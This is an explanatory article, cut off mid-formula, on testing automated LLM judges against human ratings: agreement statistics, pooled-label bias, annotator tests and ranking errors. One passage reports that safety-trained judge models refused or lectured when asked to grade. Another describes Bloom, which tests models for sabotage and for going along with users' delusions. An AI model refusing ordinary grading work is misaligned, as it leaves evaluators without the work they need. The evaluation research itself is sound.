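# Agreement with human judgments as the test of automated evaluators

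## What is an automated judge, and why is it checked against people?

An automated judge is an AI model, together with its instructions, that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems in place of a person. Developers use automated judges to rank language models (AI systems that generate text) and to check whether a new version is better than the last. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this the dominant way of evaluating language models and point to hundreds of documented industrial deployments. The usual reason to trust a judge is that its verdicts match those of human raters on a sample of items that both have graded. The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the human verdicts.

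In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of chatbot answers and asked them to vote for the better one. One request was for four headlines about a discovery in renewable bio-energy. The headlines had to be catchy and scientifically accurate, and handle the ethical dilemmas with care. Assistant A's headlines were long and mentioned ethics, while Assistant B's were short, such as "Renewable Bio-Energy to Power Cities for the Next 100 Years". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, also judged the pair and chose A because B had left out the ethics, but the human voter disagreed.

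It is hard to say what would show that either of them is wrong. B did skip part of the request, but a headline that nobody reads also fails in some way. Whenever a vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's reasoning and offered a chance to reconsider. Voters called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that the judge can help people judge better. The result could also reflect a tendency to give way to a fluent explanation, and the study's design cannot distinguish between the two.

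The person's vote in this case is a human label, the score or verdict a person gives to one output. When several people label the same item, researchers often combine their labels into a single reference verdict, the gold label, typically by taking the majority or the median. The validation sample is the set of items that people label to test a judge before researchers use it. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters, or a judge and a rater, give the same verdict.

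Ground truth is the fact, if there is one, that a label should capture, regardless of what any rater says. The number of integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10 has a ground truth, 19, but the headlines may have none beyond what readers like. Researchers often conflate human labels with ground truth. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), a study of panels of judge models, treats crowdsourced votes "as ground truth", and the phrase is common enough that readers have to check each time which of the two a writer means.

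### From translation metrics to language-model judges

Developers automated grading to save money and time, and because many tasks have no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but that method doesn't work for a test that asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. RAND, the American research institute, describes the evaluation of open-ended tasks as a choice between naive automatic metrics and costly human grading. AI agents call tools and act over many turns, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* observes that the abilities that make them useful also make them harder to evaluate.

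Tests with an answer key can also miss what users notice. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on user-shared conversations. The training raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 47.0 to 52.1. On open-ended questions, the average mark GPT-4 gave the model's answers rose from 2.61 to 6.39 out of ten.

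But that second pair of numbers comes from a judge, and someone has to show that the judge's marks are meaningful. Machine translation researchers had faced the same demand twenty years earlier. Human evaluation of a translation system could take weeks or months, while developers were changing their systems daily and needed to know which changes had helped. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed a metric they called an "automated understudy to skilled human judges". BLEU counts how many of a translation's words and sequences of up to four words also occur in reference translations by people, and it lowers the score of translations that are too short. It also caps the credit for each word at the most times that word appears in any one reference. Without this cap, a translation consisting of "the" seven times would score seven out of seven against "The cat is on the mat",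 instead of two out of seven.

To test whether BLEU could stand in for human judges, Papineni and colleagues compared its scores with people's. Ten English speakers and ten Chinese speakers living in the United States scored 250 translations from Chinese, produced by three commercial programs and two human translators. The average scores of these five sources correlated with their BLEU scores at 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Five data points are weak evidence for a correlation, especially when two of them are human translators who scored well above the programs, because a metric that only distinguished people from programs would already achieve a fairly high correlation. Papineni and colleagues also claimed only that BLEU would match human judgment on average over a whole test set, and they expected it to make errors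 on single sentences.

Comparison with human judgments soon became almost a requirement for a new metric. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin applied it to text summaries, where even a simple large-scale manual evaluation would have taken more than 3,000 hours. Lin criticised three earlier summary metrics because nobody had shown how they correlated with human judgments, and tested the new ones against a ground truth "based on human assigned scores". In 2008 the organisers of the main translation workshop, the Third Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, turned the practice into a contest. Their call for entries, *Shared Task*, invited metrics and promised to correlate each one's rankings with the human evaluation, which took over 100 people and 266 hours. In *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2008), Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues defined the human evaluation as primary and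 called automatic measures "an imperfect substitute for human assessment of translation quality".

Human rankings still take precedence over automatic ones. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the same series of evaluations, uses automatic metrics and warns that the official human ranking will supersede it. One reason is that some translation systems generate many candidates and keep the one an automatic metric scores highest, which gives them an advantage when they are graded with a similar metric. Agreement with people also still differs between averages and single items. In the companion contest for metrics, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), by Lavie and colleagues, reports that large language models were strong at ranking whole systems but weaker than older reference-based metrics on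 individual segments of text.

When language models became good enough to grade chatbots, researchers were already testing automated evaluators by their agreement with human judgments. This is a natural test for a grader meant to replace people, since it checks whether the grader gives the judgments they would have given. For open-ended answers, there was also little else to compare the grader's judgments with.

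### The MT-Bench study

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. They recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, at about $35 an hour, and obtained around 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 compared the same pairs under nearly the same instructions as the labellers, which were to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then name a winner or declare a tie. The researchers also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply.

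In "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena", GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen human labeller 85% of the time on the first question of each pair, excluding ties. Two labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement fell to 66% and the labellers' to 63%, while chance agreement would be 33%. On a sample of 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them. The paper concludes that a strong language model can approximate human preferences about as well as one person can stand in for another.

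The 85% figure is based on 859 of 1,343 comparisons. The rest involved ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. Agreement ranged from about 70% when two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart. GPT-4's apparent lead over human raters is partly a result of how agreement is calculated, as the researchers point out. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three voters.

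In the same study, GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases. This fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem itself and then graded the answers against its own solution. These errors come from a 2023 model, but they involve a different kind of question from the headlines, and the 85% figure averages over both kinds.

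In the same month LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, put the method to use. Its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed the marks GPT-4 gave on MT-Bench beside rankings from 42,000 human votes, and described the new benchmark as validated by the paper, which several LMSYS members had co-written. They had validated it as a predictor of human preferences. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety, but expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a different prompt.

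### What a human rating can be

Changing the prompt also changes how useful the human label is as a standard. *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2024) defines the gold standard, such as human experts, as what automatic metrics "should aspire to match". That definition is right for only some questions.

When the question is which reply users prefer, their own ratings are the right answer. A judge that picks the other reply has mispredicted the users, even if that reply is better on its merits. Agreement therefore measures how well the judge predicts a particular group of people, and the choice of group matters. A group of 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, may have different preferences from the visitors to a free website. Two raters can also differ without either being wrong. If a fifth of readers prefer the shorter headlines, a judge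 that correctly picks the majority's favourite every time will still disagree with that fifth.

A rater may also be applying a rule that people have adopted. Suppose a company forbids its assistant to recommend doses of prescription drugs, and a rater has to decide whether a reply breaks this policy by mentioning that most adults take one tablet twice a day. The right answer depends on a policy that people wrote and can change, but the rater is only applying the text and may have overlooked a clause. Or the text may not settle whether a general remark about most adults counts as a recommendation, in which case the question should go back to whoever owns the policy. A mismatch between judge and rater can therefore come from a bad judge, a careless rater or a vague rule, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which.

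Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, which tested 11 models on 20 sets of human labels. Agreement was among the lowest for toxicity and safety, the properties in their collection closest to questions of policy. On one set of safety labels, GPT-4o scored −0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute such results partly to the models' safety training, which made them refuse or explain when they should have graded. But individual people scored only 0.27 against the pooled human verdict on the same items, which suggests that the raters were not all applying the same rule.

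Other questions are matters of fact, such as whether a proof is correct or a program runs. In the MT-Bench study, two assistants were asked how many whole numbers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One correctly answered 19 and the other answered 20. GPT-4, the judge, was told to solve the problem independently first, but it repeated the second assistant's mistake and chose 20. If a human labeller had also chosen 20, the agreement rate would have gone up even though both were wrong. A human rating is evidence about a fact, and often good evidence, but matching it is useful only to the extent that the rater is likely to be right.

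Human ratings serve as the standard in the headlines example, where the verdict settles the question, and as evidence in the inequality example, where the verdict is fallible testimony about a fact. Policy questions fall between the two, because the rule is the standard and a rating is evidence of what the rule requires. In practice, a single vote often mixes these roles. The MT-Bench instructions told labellers to weigh accuracy and creativity together and return one verdict, and the MT-Bench paper notes that it combined several dimensions into a single number.

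Norman and colleagues have since shown that judges that predict human preferences about equally well can differ widely in how well they judge correctness. They tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, on MT-Bench's preference votes and on *JudgeBench* (2024), whose labels record whether an answer is objectively correct. With ties excluded, the judges matched the human preference votes between 79% and 85% of the time, and the best did no better than GPT-4 had in 2023. This is probably because people agree with each other only 81% of the time, which leaves little room for a judge to score higher. On correctness, the same judges ranged from 65% to 96%. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the preference votes at nearly the same rate, 84.1% and 84.8%, but scored 66.4% and 95.6% on correctness.

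## How is a judge certified, and how much agreement is enough?

There is no official procedure for certifying an automated judge, but most developers follow similar steps. They write the criteria, draw a validation sample, collect independent human labels and combine them into gold labels. They then score the judge against these labels and compare the result with a fixed threshold or a human baseline, which is how well one human rater agrees with others on the same items. Early choices can change the final score as much as the judge's quality does.

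### Criteria, sample and labels

Vague criteria leave raters more room to disagree. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, had experts compare whole pieces of work, such as slide decks and spreadsheets. The experts often weighed style and layout as well as correctness, and two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google DeepMind benchmark that also covers professional work, had experts write an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria per task, each stating a value or property the work should have. Two experts agreed 99.8% of the time on the criteria they graded.

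The judge and the human raters should also work from the same instructions. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, the expert rater and the judge used the same codebook. The one deliberate difference in Singh and colleagues' study was that the experts could open the files that came with each task, while the judge saw only the finished work and the criteria. Agreement between them therefore also tests whether the criteria contain everything a grader needs.

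The validation sample should resemble what the judge will grade later, but a random sample may contain very few failures. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a judge checked facts in meeting summaries and marked about 79% as supported by the transcript. A rater who answered "supported" every time would have agreed with this judge 79% of the time. The researchers therefore aimed to sample equal numbers of facts from each of the judge's verdicts, so that such a rater would agree only about 50% of the time. A balanced sample gives more information about rare verdicts, but its agreement rate no longer describes ordinary use. To estimate agreement in ordinary use, a developer has to weight the results for each verdict by its usual share.

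Raters label independently if they see neither each other's verdicts nor the judge's. The meeting-summary researchers removed the judge's labels and shuffled the items before people saw them. This matters because people may change their minds after seeing a judge's reasoning, as some MT-Bench voters did.

The raters also need to know enough to judge the items. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) reports that an automated judge agreed with a human rater on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers to questions about medical images. The rater, one of the study's authors, was not a medical expert, and no clinician reviewed the labels. The judge had a reference answer for each question, so a layperson could probably check much of its work. But the figure doesn't show how often a doctor would have agreed with the judge.

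Finally, researchers combine the labels into gold labels. But many items have more than one defensible rating, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. If only one person labelled an item, the gold label is that person's opinion.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that a person and a judge each pass or fail the same 100 replies from a chatbot:

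| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The agreement rate is (80 + 5) / 100, or 85%. This sounds good, but a program that passed every reply would also score 85%, because the person passed 85 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them passes a reply:

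kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the judge passes 90% of replies and the person 85%. By chance they would both pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the replies and both fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so chance agreement is 78%. Observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. The program that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

Neither number shows directly that the judge caught only 5 of the 15 replies that the person failed. This is the most important result in the table if the developer wants the judge to stop bad replies from reaching users, but it is also the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate, which is based on 100 items, runs from about 77% to 91%, while the interval for the share of failures that the judge catches, which is based on only 15, runs from about 15% to 58%.

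*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could replace people in checking BLiMP and QFrBLiMP, two benchmarks made of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be better than the other. The check was meant to find pairs whose intended answer native speakers don't support. When the models chose the better sentence in each BLiMP pair, they agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But most pairs are sound, so a model can score well by nearly always choosing the intended answer. On QFrBLiMP, the models agreed with the majority at least 90% of the time but found only 38% to 46% of the bad pairs.

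Norman and colleagues found that developers usually validate judges with the plain agreement rate, and that this overstates how well the judges can tell answers apart. Publishing the counts of each combination of judge and human verdicts solves much of the problem. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write tools for checking code, gives all four counts for each of six comparisons between its judge and a human majority. In one comparison, both were positive on 21 items and negative on 74, while only the judge was positive on 3 and only the majority on 2. From these counts, a reader can calculate that agreement was 95%, kappa was 0.86 and the judge found 21 of the 23 items the majority marked positive.

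Kappa is hard to compare across samples because it depends on how common each verdict is. If the judge and the person in the example had each passed half the replies and still agreed on 85, kappa would have been 0.70. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), at least two of the three human raters agreed on 99% of items, but their average kappa was only 0.24, partly because most items received the top score and partly because one rater was stricter than the others. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters are unreliable or that the items differed little.

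Many judges give scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. Treating a 7 and an 8 as a plain disagreement would then be too harsh, so researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Or they use the Spearman correlation, which compares the order in which two raters rank the items. If there are no ties, the formula is

rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a judge ranks five transcripts as a person does but swaps two neighbours, Σd² is 2 and rho is 0.9. A rho of 1 means identical order, and unrelated rankings give values around 0.

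Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it doesn't show when a judge consistently scores too high. Suppose a person gives five transcripts scores of 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9, and the judge gives them 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The correlation is 1, but if a score of 7 or more counts as misbehaviour, the judge flags three transcripts and the person flags two.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than either kappa or Spearman correlation. It starts from disagreement:

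alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For the 100 replies, alpha is also about 0.32. It works with any number of raters, items that some raters skipped, and ordered scores, where a larger difference can count as a larger disagreement. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, prefers it for these reasons. Weighted kappa mainly suits two raters, and Fleiss's kappa, a version for larger groups, needs the same number of ratings for every item.

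### Three certifications

Anthropic's Bloom tool generates test conversations to measure how often a model shows a particular behaviour, such as sabotage or going along with a user's delusions. A judge model reads each transcript and scores the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) first refined the judge's instructions by reading transcripts and correcting the failures they saw. They then hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75.

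They labelled the transcripts only after the instructions were final, which avoided the risk of tuning the instructions to those 40 transcripts. But the failures they had corrected came from Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and Gupta and colleagues think this is partly why these two models came first. The sample is also small, with only three or four transcripts for each behaviour. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.74 to 0.93. The result is decent evidence for the judge across the whole mixture, but very weak evidence for any single behaviour.

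Bloom mainly reports how often the score is 7 or higher, so the order of the transcripts matters less than whether the judge puts each one on the correct side of that threshold. Gupta and colleagues therefore sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most consistently on low and high scores, and the few transcripts that one rated low and the other high showed no systematic pattern. The team also checked Bloom without human labels, by testing whether it could pick out models deliberately altered to misbehave.

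Human grading for GDPval was expensive. Experts compared unlabelled work from people and models, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an experimental grader to make the same comparisons on the 220 publicly released tasks. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They released the grader because it is cheap and fast, but they don't consider it a full substitute for experts and still recommend human comparison.

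MKA's judge is an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna that opens the finished files, looks at the rendered pages and runs code to check details such as spreadsheet formulas. To test it, Singh and colleagues took one piece of work for each of 50 tasks and had three experts grade it independently, without knowing which model had produced it. The judge agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.91. Measured against the experts' majority verdict, the judge wrongly passed 7.1% of the criteria the work had failed and wrongly failed 2.1% of those the work had met. The experts graded only the more important criteria, and the researchers removed some redundant passes to keep the sample balanced. The researchers warn that the 96.2% may not carry over to minor formatting checks.

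Which of these two judges comes closer to the human baseline depends on the measure. Chance agreement in the MKA study was 57.6%, so the judge closed 91% of the gap between chance and the experts' 99.8% agreement with each other. If guessing would match a GDPval expert half the time, OpenAI's grader closed about 76% of the equivalent gap. But OpenAI's grader comes closer when disagreement rates are compared. It disagreed with experts 34% of the time, and they disagreed with each other 29% of the time. MKA's judge disagreed with experts 3.8% of the time, about nineteen times as often as they disagreed with each other. Near-unanimity among experts suggests that a criterion has a definite answer, so most of the extra disagreements by MKA's judge are probably mistakes.

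### Fixed thresholds and human baselines

A fixed threshold is the simplest way to decide whether agreement is high enough. Many researchers use a scale by Landis and Koch, on which a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, a judge reached kappas of 0.69 and 0.64 with two human reviewers on 200 grading decisions. Both values are substantial, though the reviewers reached 0.82 with each other. The judge's most common error was to accept what the reviewers had rejected. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the scores will be used, which the scale does not reflect. The benchmark's creators preferred leniency to strictness because they mainly wanted to rank models.

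An agreement threshold also needs a named statistic. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't specify which statistic to use. All four judges passed on the plain agreement rate, but only Google's Gemini passed on kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a kappa of 0.76 on reports written by professionals and 0.47 on reports written by AI. A judge that passes on human writing may therefore be unreliable on the AI writing it is supposed to grade.

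A human baseline adjusts for the difficulty of the task. If two trained people agree on only 71% of comparisons, it makes little sense to demand 90% from a judge. But a low baseline is easy to reach. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), which scores people's conversations for skills such as conflict resolution, two experts agreed with each other at kappas between 0.45 and 0.64. The judge's agreement with them was similar, and the researchers concluded that automatic rating was a scalable alternative.

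A judge can agree with a human expert about as well as two experts agree with each other, as measured by kappa, and still often miss the category when both experts choose the same one. In the study of how models respond to disagreement, the researchers sorted what happened to a model's claim into four categories. The judge had a kappa of 0.52 with the human expert, and two human experts had 0.54 with each other. On the items where both experts chose the same category, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the categories into keeping or dropping the claim, so the judge could be trusted with that coarser distinction.

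The human baseline often comes from a small part of the sample. In the same study, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled only 100 of them. In the conversation study, about half of the conversations had at least one expert rating, and half of those had a second. An agreement rate between 50% and 85%, measured on 100 doubly labelled items, has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus seven to ten points. A judge that appears five points behind or ahead of the human baseline may therefore be level with it.

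The result also depends on which people supply the baseline. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels of human coders with those of language models and crowd workers on 20 texts from each of 14 published papers. The models' average alpha with the coders was 0.33, and the crowd workers' was 0.20. A model could therefore be better than a crowd worker and still be a poor replacement for a trained coder.

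### Why a pooled label flatters the judge

Most studies compare the judge with a gold label pooled from several people, but compare people with each other. This is unfair to the people, because pooling cancels out some individual errors, so the judge is compared with a less noisy label than they are.

Suppose every rater gives the right pass-or-fail verdict 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two raters then agree 68% of the time, because they are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%. The majority of three such raters is right 89.6% of the time. A judge that is as accurate as each rater, and whose errors are also independent, will agree with this majority about 74% of the time. It seems to beat the human baseline of 68% by six points, although it is no more accurate than any single rater.

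*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) reports how well OpenAI's o3 model agreed with three human raters on whether images matched descriptions. The raters' kappas with each other ranged from 0.64 to 0.68, and o3's kappas with the individual raters were slightly lower, at 0.57 to 0.61. Its kappa with the raters' majority label was 0.65, which made it seem as good as a person. The researchers concluded that o3 was close to an additional rater but not interchangeable with one, and they kept the human labels for their main experiments.

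*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) has the same problem. On three questions, its judges' kappas with labels pooled from five experts were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84. These values fall within the range of kappas between pairs of experts, which the researchers took as support for using the judges. But a single expert might well have scored higher against the pooled labels of the others.

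He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how much this matters in software engineering, where researchers use judges to rate summaries of code, the messages programmers write to explain a change, and the readability of code. They took the best judge from each of three earlier studies and compared it with a matched human baseline. To calculate the baseline, they hold out each rater in turn and compare that rater with the median of the others, so that people also get the benefit of a pooled target. The three sets had 1,163 summaries with three ratings each, 400 commit messages with six and 124 code snippets with nine. Some of the results, as Krippendorff's alpha:

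| Rated quality | Judge | Judge with pooled label | People with each other | Held-out person with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries in Java: content | GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Code summaries in Python: content | GPT-4-turbo | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages: what changed | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
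| Code readability | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

On the reasons for a change and on readability, the judge is ahead of people in the usual comparison but behind them when the baseline is matched. That shortfall is only 0.03 on reasons and is not statistically significant on readability. He and colleagues also avoided pooling altogether by treating the judge as one more rater and comparing it with individuals. The judge came out behind the human raters in all nine comparisons, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance only for readability.

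A judge can also appear to outperform people on disputed items. When He and colleagues looked only at Java summaries to which all three raters gave different content scores, the raters' agreement fell to about zero, while GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 with the pooled label. The model kept this lead against the matched baseline. This might suggest that the model finds a sensible middle position when people cannot.

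But the researchers had selected these summaries because the raters disagreed, which guarantees low agreement among those raters and gives an advantage to anyone whose ratings played no part in the selection. To measure this advantage, He and colleagues held out one human rater, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as if that person were the judge. The held-out rater led the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries, so its lead is not evidence of superhuman judgment.

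The commit messages had six raters, so three could select the disputed items and the other three could be used for scoring. On disputed reasons for a change, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label had been 0.63, while agreement among people had been 0.40. This lead of 0.24 fell to 0.06 with the matched baseline, and to 0.03 when separate groups of raters were used for selection and scoring. Compared with individual raters, GPT-4 still had a small but statistically significant advantage of 0.07 on these items.

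Newer judges didn't do consistently better. When He and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine the ratings of several agents, each of the five beat the original study's best judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. The five judges' alphas were between 0.52 and 0.68 even on summaries whose content all three people had scored identically, so disagreement among the raters cannot explain those values.

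When a single number is needed, He and colleagues suggest one that gives more weight to items on which people agree. In their example, a summary that three people rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 doesn't count. On this measure, random scoring gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. GPT-4 gets 0.87 on the reasons for a change and 0.75 on what changed. They recommend reporting this number with separate results for agreed and disputed items, and keeping people in charge of the disputed ones.

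### The alternative annotator test

A matched baseline shows how much a judge differs from a human rater, but a developer still has to decide whether the difference is acceptable. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a yes-or-no decision. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 labelled items.

Suppose that raters A, B and C have each passed or failed the same replies. The developer first sets A's labels aside and compares both A and the judge with B and C. If B, C and the judge pass a reply that A fails, the judge represents the remaining raters better than A does on that reply. If A and the judge give the same verdict, they tie and both get credit. The share of replies on which the judge does at least as well as A is the judge's advantage probability. A has an advantage probability too,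 which is the share of replies on which A does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats A if

judge's advantage probability > A's advantage probability − ε

and the difference is statistically significant. The allowance ε reflects the fact that human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The developer then repeats the comparison with B and C held out, corrects for having run several tests, and counts how many people the judge has beaten. It passes if it beats at least half of them, which means two out of three here.

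The allowance is generous enough that, with expert raters and enough items, a judge with an advantage probability of 75% can beat a person with 90%. The judge gets the most leeway against the best-qualified raters because they are the most expensive. Passing therefore means that the judge is good enough for the price, not that it is as good as an expert.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten sets of human labels. Almost all the models passed on four of the sets. None passed on MT-Bench with any of the prompts, and on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, two models passed, but only after the prompt included labelled examples. On the MT-Bench labels, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts. This doesn't contradict the MT-Bench study's favourable conclusion about GPT-4, because failing the test doesn't show that a judge is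 worse than people. When the remaining raters often disagree with each other, the data can't establish whether the judge or the excluded rater represents them better, and the judge fails by default.

Calderon and colleagues also proved that, by their measure, the ideal judge for pass-or-fail labels always predicts the majority vote. The test therefore measures how well a judge represents the raters. If the raters share a mistake, a judge that also makes it scores higher than one that avoids it.

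The test works best when the same people label every item, which is often impractical, for example when crowd workers each label only a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a version that needs at least three labels per item but doesn't need to know who gave them. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three labels with the judge's, and measures how much this changes Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if the data show that disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, grows by less than 10%. This allows alpha to fall from 0.60 to about 0.56, or from 0.90 to about 0.89.

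Omar and colleagues ran this test on 18 models and 20 sets of labels for text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, the judges passed in 71 of 201 cases. With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95. The result depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about loneliness, where people agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.90. About 100 items were often enough to reach a decision.

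Omar and colleagues could check whether passing the test goes with accuracy on one of their image sets, because it has reference labels from another source. The human raters were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works for a task on which people are nearly always right.

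The test is much less informative when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their sets of preferences between AI-generated outputs had a lower alpha than that, and for preferences between synthetic voices it was 0.01. Replacing one of those raters with a judge would change the alpha very little, because the raters hardly agreed with each other.

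## What can a high agreement score fail to show?

Agreement rates are measured on single items, but developers mostly use judges to compare whole systems. A judge can match the human labels on nine items in ten and still rank the worse of two systems first, even if every human label is correct. The agreement rate counts the judge's errors but doesn't show which system they favor.

### How errors reverse a ranking

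Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a judge's performance on a system with three numbers. The true score, b, is the share of the system's answers that are really right. The true positive rate, p, is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and the true negative rate, q, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The agreement rate is then

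agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

and the judge bias, which is the average score the judge awards minus the true score, is

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

In the formula for bias, (1 − q)(1 − b) is the share of answers that the judge wrongly passes, and (1 − p)b is the share that it wrongly fails. The disagreement rate is the sum of these shares, and the bias is the difference between them. If false passes and false fails are equally common, they cancel and the judge has no bias, however often it is wrong. If all the errors go the same way, the bias is as large as the disagreement rate. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with agreement r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction, provided the system gives enough wrong answers for the judge to pass by mistake or enough right answers for it to fail.

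Suppose that a judge grades 100 answers from each of two systems:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 10 | 0 |
| Right answers that the judge fails | 0 | 10 |
| Judge's score | 80 | 68 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Judge bias, in points | +10 | −10 |

System Y is 8 points better than System X, but the judge scores it 12 points worse. Cohen's kappa doesn't reveal this error, since it is 0.74 for X and 0.75 for Y. A check for bias would also miss it if the developer pooled the two systems, because the judge passes 148 of the 200 answers and 148 are correct. The error appears only when the developer calculates the bias for each system separately.

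In the worst case, a judge with agreement rate r overrates one system by 1 − r and underrates the other by the same amount. Its ranking of two systems is therefore guaranteed to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), or 20 points at 90% agreement. The best models often differ by only a few points. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, a judge would need more than 99% agreement on every model to rank them reliably.

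That is a worst case, and it requires the judge to make different kinds of errors on different systems. If p and q are the same for every system, the judge's average score is

(1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b

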